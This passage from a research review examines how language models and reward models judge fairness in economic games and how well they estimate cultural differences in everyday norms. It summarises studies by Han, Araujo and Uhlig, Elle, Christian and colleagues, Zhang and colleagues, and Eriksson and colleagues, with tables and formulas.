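Han and colleagues also trained two of the models on the human answers. Phi-4-14B improved on the questions about whether a share was acceptable, but it did so by giving the most common human answer instead of learning to distinguish the cases. A grader that did the same could look fairly accurate while ignoring the minority's answers. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, lost more than 40 percent of its accuracy on the swap questions. The researchers blame the small dataset and don't conclude that this kind of training can't work.

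#### Strictness and self-interest

These judgments concern the participant's own bundle, so an apparently strict standard of fairness could also be a wish for more. In one version of the experiment, participants also knew how much each of the other pirates valued their own bundle and the participant's. When a swap that helped both sides was available, the models made one at least 80 percent of the time, and people did so less than half the time. When a swap would benefit another pirate at the participant's expense, people made it in 17 percent of cases and most models never did.

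The written reasoning of three models suggests that the wording of the question determines which fairness criterion they apply. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly compared it with an equal share or with the other bundles. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered only their own payoff, unless the division was envy-free. Another language model labeled this reasoning, and a second one largely agreed with its labels. The wording also affected people, who judged 73 percent of bundles fair when asked about acceptability and 31 percent when asked about swapping.

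Models approved fewer divisions when the question used the word "fair" instead of "acceptable", though the wording affected the more advanced reasoning models less. Recasting the pirates as siblings, competitors or refugees made little consistent difference. The wording of the grading question may matter more than the scenario.

Unlike Han and colleagues, Liu and colleagues asked models to judge divisions between other people, as a grader does. The observer in their experiment had no share to improve. Most of the models were strict in both settings, so self-interest probably does not fully explain their strictness.

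### What models offer when they divide

The offers a model makes might reveal the fairness standard it uses to grade others. A model that always offers half presumably favors equal splits, so it might give a lower grade to an agent that offers less. Several experiments make it possible to test this.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both roles in the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The model acted for itself or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI. The table gives averages over all these conditions.

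| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Across the six models, those that offered more also tended to demand more, with a correlation of about 0.9. But each model offered between 7 and 34 percentage points more than it demanded. Llama-3.3-70B offered 44 percent but would accept 10, so inferring its standard from its offers would overestimate the share it demands.

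Offers also depend heavily on the situation. In the $10 game against another AI, Llama-3.3-70B's estimated offer was about 92 percent when it acted for itself and 20 percent when it advised a person. A standard of fairness could allow some difference between these cases, but 72 points seems too large.

The models' explanations suggest why offers can be so high. Many present refusal as the main danger and giving up money as the way to avoid it. Mistral-7B, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI. The abstract of a revised version by Araujo and Uhlig attributes the apparently altruistic offers to the risk of refusal. They caution that a model's stated reasons don't reliably reveal how it arrived at an offer. But if the risk of refusal does explain the offers, an offer of 90 percent reflects a very cautious guess about the other player and is weak evidence of what the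 model considers fair.

#### Removing the threat of refusal

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both the dictator game, in which the recipient can't refuse, and the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game. The other five gave more in the dictator game, so for them the difference between the games can't measure how much the risk of refusal raises offers.

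Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 2 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45 percent for GPT-5.1. The instructions explained that a proposer who wants to earn as much as possible should offer the minimum, as long as the responder also wants to earn as much as possible. This wording came from an experiment in Northeast India, whose researchers chose it to encourage low offers. People in that experiment offered 19 percent on average. A model could therefore make a low offer because it followed the argument in the prompt, regardless of how it would judge another player's low offer.

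Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models on ten neutral versions of the dictator game. Most tended to split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. The researchers also varied the *system prompt*, the background instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually changed little. Longer ones from commercial chatbots made several models more generous. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini gave away more with DeepSeek's or Grok's prompt. Gemini was also far more generous when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", a difference that no fairness norm explains.

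Newer consumer chatbots may behave more alike. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with five of them, which offered between 30 and 47 percent. But the smallest share the chatbots would accept rose by 11 to 26 percentage points when they acted for a person, so even a model's refusals depend on whom it represents, and a grader represents neither player.

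#### The same model as player and judge

Three of the models that judged divisions in the study by Liu and colleagues also divided money in other studies. DeepSeek-V3 fits the idea that a model's offers reveal the standard it uses to judge others, because the same version stayed close to equal splits in the dictator game and punished people who took slightly more than half. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 don't fit this idea. As observers, GPT-3.5 and a version of R1 punished strangers for keeping 16 points out of 30, but both models offered much less than half when they divided money themselves. In the experiments by Polachek and colleagues, GPT-3.5 offered 28 percent on average in the ultimatum game and usually gave less in the dictator game. R1 gave the recipient almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee.

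The instructions may explain why R1 behaved in a way that would seem hypocritical in a person. One prompt recommended the smallest possible offer, and the other gave the model a persona and asked about its emotions. To separate the effects of the role and the prompt, a researcher would have to keep the instructions as similar as possible and change only the task.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models for the fairest division of the same goods among the same recipients, either by proposing one or by choosing from a menu. In one problem, only one division made everyone equally well off. About 33 percent of people proposed it, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. When that division was on a menu, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 80 percent of the time.

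Part of the reason is probably that an equal division of objects is much easier to recognize than to find. The models often handed out the goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely leads to equality. Stronger models may search better, so this gap could have narrowed since. But some differences in how the models chose from the menu had little to do with search. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 picked the perfectly equal option from the menu less than 2 percent of the time, and Gemini usually preferred the division with the largest total value.

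A model's offers therefore seem to be weak evidence of how it would grade. They depend on its fairness standard, but also on its guesses about the other player, its role, the advice in the prompt and its ability to find a suitable division. A developer who wants to know the model's standard as a grader has to ask it to grade, which removes most of these other influences, though the wording of the question still affects its answer.

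### Which society the strict standard resembles

When judging, most of these models approve of equal or envy-free divisions and object to small departures from them. Comparisons with people don't support attributing this standard to a particular society, such as the United States, where much of the training text comes from. The models were stricter than both groups they were compared with. They punished more than a sample of young Chinese speakers did, and most of them accepted fewer imperfect divisions than a sample concentrated in the United States and Canada.

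A model's approval of equal splits also can't show which society's norms it applies, because half was the most common offer in places as different as Lamalera, the Orma communities of Kenya and the villages of Yasawa. Societies differ more in how far a division can depart from half before people object. Among the groups in the field experiments, the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya may be the closest match to the models on this point. They roughly fit Henrich's prediction that observers in large communities will most often punish any offer below half. This match doesn't show that the models learned fairness from them, because two groups can share a cutoff for unrelated reasons, and a model could arrive at the same cutoff by applying "equal is fair" as a rule.

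The origin of the rule is also uncertain. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite makes their offers generous, and Polachek and colleagues point to the emphasis on fairness in internet text. Neither team tested its explanation by comparing a model before and after such training, and both were explaining offers rather than judgments.

To connect the standard with a society, researchers would need to ask people in many places the same question about the same divisions. A good match would be a society where almost everyone punishes a 16:14 split, almost no one punishes 15:15, and people punish 20:10 hardly more than 16:14. The Chinese-speaking participants did not behave this way. The field experiments varied offers in steps of 10 percent, which are too coarse to show whether anyone else does.

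## Audits of what reward models prefer

Unlike the models in the experiments described so far, which answered in words, a reward model outputs a number. Researchers can therefore measure its standard by writing candidate answers themselves and seeing which ones it scores highest.

### Why the scores can be read directly

A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a judge has chosen one and rejected the other. If *P* is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the judge's choice, training reduces this loss:

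$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected}) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

Suppose a judge prefers accepting an offer of 30 to refusing it, but the model scores acceptance at 0.5 and refusal at 1.0. The formula gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.38, for a loss of 0.97. Training raises the acceptance score and lowers the refusal score. If they reach 1.2 and 0.4, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37.

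Only the gap between a reward model's scores is meaningful, so an auditor can learn a lot by scoring several answers to the same question. A chatbot asked for its opinion may refuse, give an invalid answer, or change its answer when the format changes, but a reward model returns a score for any answer the auditor supplies, including ones a chatbot would never write.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. (A token is a word, word fragment or symbol.) Models built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer.

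The scores also reflect things other than values, such as word frequency, since common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The models also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones when the question asked for the greatest thing, and this reversed when it asked for the worst. An audit of fairness would have to vary its wording too, because asking which reply is fairest and which is most unfair might not produce opposite rankings.

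### Comparing scores with survey answers

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the opinions of demographic groups, drawn from two datasets. OpinionQA contains 493 questions from surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. PRISM contains 27,172 conversations in which people from many parts of the world gave feedback on language models.

For each question *q*, the reward model scores every possible answer. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, so that they resemble the answers of a group of people:

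$$P(\text{answer } c) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{k} e^{r(q,k)}}$$

The next step measures the distance *D* between these shares and a group's actual answers. For ordered answers, such as a scale from "very good" to "very bad", Elle uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much of the distribution would have to move and how many steps along the scale. For unordered answers, Elle uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order. Dividing by the largest possible distance and averaging over all questions *Q* gives a match between 0 and 1:

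$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{D(\text{model}, \text{group})}{D_{\max}}\right)$$

The table uses made-up data to show how to read the result. The first row gives one group's answers to a survey question about how fair a 70:30 split is. The other rows show how closely each of three reward models matches the group, measured by Wasserstein distance.

| | Fair | Somewhat unfair | Very unfair | Match |
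|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's answers | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Model with scores 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Model with scores 4, 2, 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.72 |
| Model with scores 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.85 |

The last model gives every answer the same score, yet it matches the group almost as well as the first. Its match would still be 0.84 with the Jensen-Shannon distance. Doubling the first model's scores leaves its ranking of the answers unchanged but lowers its match from 0.86 to 0.72. A model can therefore match the group well because it has no strong preference, or poorly because its preference, though the same as the group's, is too strong.

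This makes Elle's overall results hard to interpret. On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 for the model Beaver to 0.93 for Pythia-7B. The match depended more on the model than on the demographic group. Some of the difference between models could come from how widely each one spreads its scores.

#### Which groups the models match

Elle puts more weight on the order of the groups. In OpinionQA, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means that two models ranked the groups identically.

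Six of the seven models in that average agreed closely, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.99, but the seventh, UltraRM, had almost no correlation with any of them (−0.08 to 0.16). Agreement was weaker on PRISM, where correlations between models ranged from 0.09 to 0.67.

People who call themselves very liberal and people who call themselves very conservative both ranked near the bottom, and Democrats and Republicans both ranked below independents. This order may reflect a political or social outlook shared by the six models, or it may arise because their scores divide fairly evenly among the answers. A model with evenly divided scores will match groups whose members disagree with each other better than groups with a strong common view. Comparing each group with a model that scores all answers equally would show how much of the order this explains.

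OpinionQA covers only people in the United States, so results on it would not show whether a reward model's opinions are closer to those of Americans or, say, Kenyans. PRISM could help because it records where participants live, but Elle breaks down the PRISM results by traits such as age, education and ethnicity, not by location.

#### Telling a reward model whose view to take

Elle tested whether naming a group in the prompt brings a reward model's scores closer to that group's opinions. The prompts covered 12 traits and took three forms: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait followed by the group's answer. None of the three reliably brought the scores closer, and most models matched the group's opinions better without them. The effects were statistically significant but small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15).

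These models date from 2023, and the largest has 13 billion parameters, so newer ones may respond better. A reward model also learns to compare responses rather than to follow instructions about whose standard to use, so adding "judge this as a Hadza observer would" might change little. Elle did not test prompted graders, which could respond quite differently.

### Rankings and score gaps

Elle argues that the order matters more than the numbers because any two reward models with the same preference rankings will produce the same results in training. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify an auditor ignoring the size of the gaps, because the claim is about rankings of responses and the evidence above is about rankings of groups. Two reward models can rank 60 groups in the same order by how closely they match them and still disagree about which answer is best.

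Even for responses, the claim holds only in some cases. If a system generates 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order matters. The gaps matter once an action can have more than one outcome. Suppose an agent has an offer of 30 out of 100 and can accept it or hold out for an equal split. Holding out succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in no deal. Two reward models rank the outcomes identically:

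| Outcome | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3 | 3 |
| 30 for the agent | 1 | 2 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Holding out earns an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 under both A and B. Accepting earns 1 under A and 2 under B, so A trains the agent to refuse the 30 and B trains it to accept. An audit that recorded only rankings would miss this difference.

Gaps can matter without uncertainty too. Developers usually penalize an agent for moving too far from the model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the agent that this kind of training aims at:

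$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π is the probability of giving reply *y* to prompt *x*, *β* sets how strongly the reward counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to be firm, to compromise or to give in, and *β* is 1. If the three replies score 2, 1 and 0 respectively, the trained agent compromises 24 percent of the time. If they score 2, 1.9 and 0, it compromises 44 percent of the time, although the ranking is the same.

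Some training algorithms rescale the scores within each batch of replies, so doubling every score makes no difference. But a compromise that scores just below a firm reply still gets more reward than one that scores halfway down the range. To predict what an agent will learn, an auditor therefore needs to know the relative gaps between scores as well as their order.

### Values inherited from the underlying model

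A reward model's standard comes only partly from the judges' choices. Christian and colleagues compare two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model rated variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom".

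To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers used ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, to score words from two psychological dictionaries. One dictionary sorts words into *agency*, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, which concerns relationships ("friends", "family"). They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

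Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a bias toward certain words. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the 10 highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they favored agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models.

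The second dictionary includes words about fairness. Llama-based models ranked these words higher than Gemma-based models did for "the best thing", but the difference was not significant for "the worst thing". A high score for a fairness word wouldn't show which division a model considers fair, so it is little evidence of whether the model would approve of refusing an offer of 30.

#### How much preference data it takes

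The researchers traced the difference to the original language models, where the probabilities of the same words showed the same pattern before preference training. They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical settings and data. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing when they used a set of about 77,000 preference pairs.

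The gap between Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared with about 100,000 preference pairs or more, and the choice between two datasets made little difference. That much data did not close the gap between either model and Alibaba's Qwen, which favored communion even more than Gemma did. Two reward models from another developer still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because the developer used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

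This is a problem for anyone who wants a grader to follow a particular society's norm. A developer could ask people in one region to compare negotiation transcripts and train a reward model on their choices. But even a large field study would collect only a few thousand comparisons, far fewer than the 100,000 pairs needed in the experiments. Fewer might be enough if they all concerned one narrow question, but the experiments didn't test that.

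#### Competition, cooperation and culture

In a negotiation, a grader that favors agency might give a higher score to an agent that holds out for a better price, while a grader that favors communion might give a higher score to one that accepts less to keep a good relationship. If so, two developers with the same preference data could train bargainers that differ in toughness because they started from different models. The bargainers would resemble the "competitive" and "push-over" agents that Kwon and colleagues produced on purpose, but their styles would be unintended.

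No one has tested whether a reward model's ranking of one-word answers predicts how it grades social behavior. A model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" as a one-word answer might still favor compromise when it scores a whole conversation. Refusing an offer of 30 out of 100 could also count as agency, because the agent stands up for itself, or as communion, because it defends a standard that people share.

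The results are not evidence about culture either. Christian and colleagues asked all their questions in English and did not compare the scores with any group of people. Meta and Google are both American companies, so country of origin can't explain the difference between Llama and Gemma. Qwen's stronger preference for communion doesn't necessarily reflect Chinese values, since Gemma also leans toward communion relative to Llama. One Chinese model and two American ones are too few to separate a country's influence from other differences between developers.

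### Testing knowledge of ten cultures

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, introduce CARB, a benchmark of reward models' cultural awareness. Its 8,576 questions, in ten languages, cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language, such as idioms. Each question comes with one appropriate response and three inappropriate ones, so random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

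The benchmark tests trained reward models and prompted language models. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the two best prompted models and the best trained reward model, which came fifth overall.

| Language | Qwen3-235B (prompted) | GPT-4.1 (prompted) | Skywork-Gemma-27B (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4 | 85.3 | 78.1 |
| Chinese | 81.4 | 78.3 | 74.9 |
| Thai | 79.8 | 78.4 | 73.6 |
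| Vietnamese | 78.4 | 73.5 | 69.9 |
| Japanese | 78.1 | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| Russian | 78.0 | 76.9 | 71.5 |
| Korean | 76.4 | 77.5 | 74.0 |
| Spanish | 72.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 |
| English | 71.5 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| Arabic | 69.9 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Average | 76.5 | 75.9 | 73.0 |

Arabic has the lowest scores for all three, but English scores nearly as low for the prompted models, so the results don't simply favor Western cultures. The languages aren't fully comparable, because the questions differ. In the English idiom and politeness questions, for instance, the right and wrong responses are often nearly equally good. The benchmark also treats each language as one culture, grouping Saudi Arabia with Iraq and Jordan, and Spain with Mexico. The field experiments found large differences even between neighboring villages, so groups this broad could hide a lot of variation.

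#### Knowing a norm and applying it

Values were the hardest domain and the one closest to fairness. The questions come from the World Values Survey. One prompt asks for an answer, from a Japanese person's point of view, on how strongly they agree, from 1 to 10, that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The survey's figure for Japan is 8. The correct response expresses strong agreement, and the three wrong ones reject the statement.

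A grader can get this right by predicting how Japanese people tend to answer. The prompt names the country, so the result doesn't show which standard the grader would apply if no country were named. The scoring also counts an unusual answer as a mistake, although some Japanese people may hold that view. Applied to fairness, this design would reward a grader for predicting the average Mapuche offer and penalize it for accepting the different offers that many Mapuche make.

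Three student annotators, who could consult the source material, checked 200 questions per language. They agreed with one another about 72 percent of the time on whether the response meant to be right was appropriate, and 81 percent of the time on whether those meant to be wrong were incorrect.

Some graders also relied on superficial cues. Zhang and colleagues edited 100 responses each about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. The better graders' scores changed a lot when the researchers altered the cultural fact itself. The weaker graders' scores changed more when the researchers removed the name of the culture, switched the language or rephrased the sentence. Training with a weak grader could teach an agent to mention a culture often without following its norms. As one possible remedy, the researchers also trained graders to write out cultural criteria before judging.

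#### From the grader to the agent

Unlike the other audits, the CARB audit tests whether a reward model's results carry over to the language models it guides. Four language models each wrote 16 answers to every question in three other cultural knowledge benchmarks, and 20 reward models each picked the best answers. Reward models that scored higher on CARB generally picked better answers, with rank correlations from 0.34 to 0.83. Scores on a multilingual benchmark of general ability predicted the quality of the chosen answers less well, with correlations from 0.02 to 0.41, so general ability alone probably doesn't explain why CARB scores do.

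In the other experiment, the researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the copies' performance on two of the three tests of cultural knowledge. On one of these tests, the copies' average ratings ranged from 3.0 to 5.1 out of 10, depending on which reward model was used to train them.

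The answers a reward model scores as culturally appropriate thus do seem to affect how a model trained with it behaves. A fairness norm passing from a grader to an agent in the same way is therefore more plausible, but both tests measured cultural knowledge, and GPT-4o rated many of the answers. None of the audits by Elle, Christian and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues had a reward model score an economic game, so they don't show how large an offer must be before a reward model scores accepting it higher than refusing it.

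## Whether models know how norms differ between societies

A developer can try to stop a grader from applying its default standard everywhere by adding an instruction such as "judge this as people in Ghana would". That works only if the model knows what people in Ghana think. The CARB audit found that graders often pick the appropriate answer when a question names a culture, but a grader can pick the right answer out of four without knowing how far that culture differs from others.

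In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether models know how norms differ between societies, using a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey combined 15 everyday behaviors, such as arguing, kissing and bargaining, with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party. People rated each scenario from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then had models estimate each scenario's average rating in each society five times, and averaged the five estimates.

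The researchers explored the data with GPT-5 and then checked their two main findings with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of all four models have since released newer ones, which may do better. The researchers used some of these, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, to review drafts of the paper but did not test them.

### Errors of size and errors of pattern

A model can misjudge how much societies differ or how they rank. Suppose people in four societies refuse any offer below 10, 20, 40 and 50 percent, respectively. The table shows three made-up sets of estimates of these thresholds. "Size" is the standard deviation of the estimates across societies divided by that of the true values.

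| | A | B | C | D | Size | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True threshold | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | | |
| Compressed estimates | 20 | 25 | 35 | 40 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Misordered estimates | 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Compressed and misordered | 25 | 35 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Suppose a grader judges an agent that refused an offer of 30. With the compressed estimates, the grader is right in all four societies, although it would be wrong about an offer of 45, which people in D refuse. With the misordered estimates, it approves of the refusal in B, where people would have accepted 30, and penalizes it in C, where people would also have refused.

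All four models resembled the last row of the table. *Compression* means that a model's estimates differ less between societies than the measured norms do.

| Model | Size of differences | Average correlation | Average rating compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | −0.44 |

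Eriksson and colleagues calculated the correlation across societies for each scenario, then averaged over scenarios. Depending on the model, between 49 and 66 percent of the scenarios had a correlation below 0.30. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this. Correcting for it raises the size of the differences to between 47 and 54 percent. Correcting for both sampling error and noise in the models' answers raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

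The survey samples are a more serious worry because they were not nationally representative, and on average 70 percent of the respondents were students. But differences between societies on matters such as belief in God matched those in representative surveys well. Telling GPT-5 to estimate the views of university students also barely improved its estimates, which had a correlation of 0.30 with the students' ratings, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt.

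Stretching a model's estimates away from the average can fix compression, but it can also increase the error. In the made-up example, it corrects the compressed estimates exactly. In the last row, however, doubling each estimate's distance from the average produces the misordered row and raises the average squared error from 237.5 to 350.

A forecaster who knows little about individual societies is sensible to make estimates that vary somewhat less than the true values. With a correlation of 0.3, squared errors are smallest when the estimates vary about 30 percent as much as the true values, and the four models' estimates varied more than their correlations justified. A grader that spread its estimates further apart would treat societies more differently but no more accurately. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts didn't elicit it.

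### Why a model can look accurate in every country

The same models did well within each society. Across the 150 scenarios, their estimates for a society correlated with its actual ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. In the average society, a model's estimates were closer to the group's ratings than the personal ratings of 46 to 82 percent of respondents were, depending on the model. (The respondents were giving their own opinions and not trying to guess the average, so this is a fairly easy comparison to win.)

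These results are compatible because people everywhere agree on a lot. Almost everywhere, laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral, so a model that had learned only the worldwide average would still do well in most countries. A developer who checked a grader one country at a time could find high agreement in all of them and mistake this for local knowledge. To detect the problem, the developer would have to compare the grader's verdicts on the same behavior across countries.

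The models also rated behavior as less acceptable than people did (last column of the table), and their ratings within a society were spread 33 to 58 percent more widely. Most models similarly drew sharp lines when judging unequal divisions, though the two findings could have different causes. A grader that roughly knows a society's norm might still apply it too severely.

### Kissing, bargaining and other behaviors

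Some behaviors were much easier than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.16 for arguing, 0.12 for bargaining and 0.07 for talking. Mostly the same behaviors were easy for all four models.

The survey also asked whether someone who disapproved of a behavior would object mainly because it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The more often people chose "vulgar" for a behavior, the better the models identified which societies were more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.88 across the 15 behaviors). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity, so that more of this information reaches the training text. They call this provisional because 15 behaviors are few.

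These results are discouraging for the use of models to grade fairness. An unfair division seems closer to inconsiderate than to vulgar behavior, and the models did not do reliably better on scenarios that people found inconsiderate. Bargaining, the behavior most like the negotiations that graders score, was among the hardest for GPT-5. However, the survey question was whether it is appropriate to bargain at all in a given place. A model could get that wrong and still correctly predict what people there consider a fair price.

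### Economic development

The models' estimates were closer to the survey in more developed societies. The researchers removed each society's average difference from the model so that general severity would not count as error. The remaining error was smaller in societies with higher scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index, with correlations from −0.52 to −0.77.

Eriksson and colleagues caution against concluding that models know rich countries' norms better because more text comes from those countries, since the norms of developed societies are also easier to predict. Ratings in these societies were closer to the average of all other societies, and they differed more from one scenario to the next, which suits models that exaggerate such differences. Adjusting for these two properties removed most of the link between development and how well models predicted norms, and left no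 significant link for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. However, development and the spread of ratings are so closely correlated (*r* = 0.71) that the analysis can't cleanly separate their effects.

Knowledge of a norm can also go out of date, as with the Achuar and Quichua, whose relative generosity shifted within a few years. The researchers compared the new survey with one from about twenty years earlier, using the 26 societies and 120 scenarios that both covered, and had the models estimate ratings for both periods. The models got the direction of change right in 46 to 65 percent of the scenarios. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the 56 percent that would come from guessing "more acceptable" for every scenario.

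### Prompts in local languages

A model might give answers closer to local norms when prompted in the local language. Eriksson and colleagues tested this in 16 societies with 30 of the scenarios, using the survey's own translations of them.

| Model | Correlation, English prompt | Correlation, local language | Size of differences, English prompt | Size of differences, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
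| GPT-5 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 46% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 41% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 41% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 0.43 | 47% | 58% |

Both errors shrank, but unevenly. Claude's estimates came to vary almost as much as the survey's, but their correlation with the survey hardly rose, which means that much of the added variation did not match real differences between societies. In a further test, the researchers prompted each model about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The added variation followed the real differences more closely in two of the four models.

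Language also can't help a model tell apart two societies that share a language. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire and gave different ratings, but no model recovered the difference in either English or Arabic.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral and civic judgments in several languages with large surveys of values. The model's judgments varied with the language, but not in a way that preserved the diversity of moral views between countries. Its judgments matched the surveys best for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries.

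#### Cooperation in five languages

A model's behavior in games also changes with the language of the prompt. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two suspects each choose to cooperate with the other or defect. Whatever the other does, a player gets a lighter penalty by defecting, but each gets 6 if both defect and only 2 if both cooperate. Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself. The prompts described half of the players as cooperative and the other half as selfish. The table shows how often players cooperated at these penalties.

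| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 37% | 26% | 69% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86% | 55% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 78% | 81% | 70% | 83% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 42% | 37% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| Grok 4.20 | 88% | 80% | 99% | 54% | 84% |

The languages that produce the most cooperation differ from model to model, though they should be roughly the same if using a language led models to apply its speakers' norms. Claude cooperated most in Chinese, the language in which Grok and Gemini cooperated least. Across all the payoffs that Han, Huynh and colleagues tried, language alone accounted for 1.5 percent of the variation in cooperation rates, while the particular pairing of model and language accounted for 17 percent.

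Even a single model's ranking of the languages isn't stable. Dividing all the penalties by 100 leaves the incentives unchanged, yet it moved French from fourth to first in Claude's ranking, at 65 percent. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also mistakenly told players to maximize their reward after describing penalties. The researchers therefore treat the five prompts as different stimuli and draw no conclusions about culture.

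These models were playing rather than grading, and most are smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' models. But the results suggest that translating a grader's instructions is an unreliable way to localize it. The translation may well change the grades, but that change would not be evidence that they had moved toward the local norm.

### Answers to a prompt that names no society

Most graders get no instruction about whose norms to apply. Eriksson and colleagues imitated this case with an *unconditioned prompt*, which asked for ratings of the 150 scenarios without naming a society. They then compared these ratings with the same model's estimates for each of the 90 societies.

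For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest match was the model's estimate for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was Australia, with the United States just behind. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also close. The models' profile of the United States ranked between 40th and 81st of 90 in closeness to their average profile of the other societies, so the match didn't arise because they estimated American norms to be typical.

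This comparison uses only the models' own answers and none from Americans, so it doesn't show that the models have American norms. When the researchers compared the unconditioned answers with people's ratings, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

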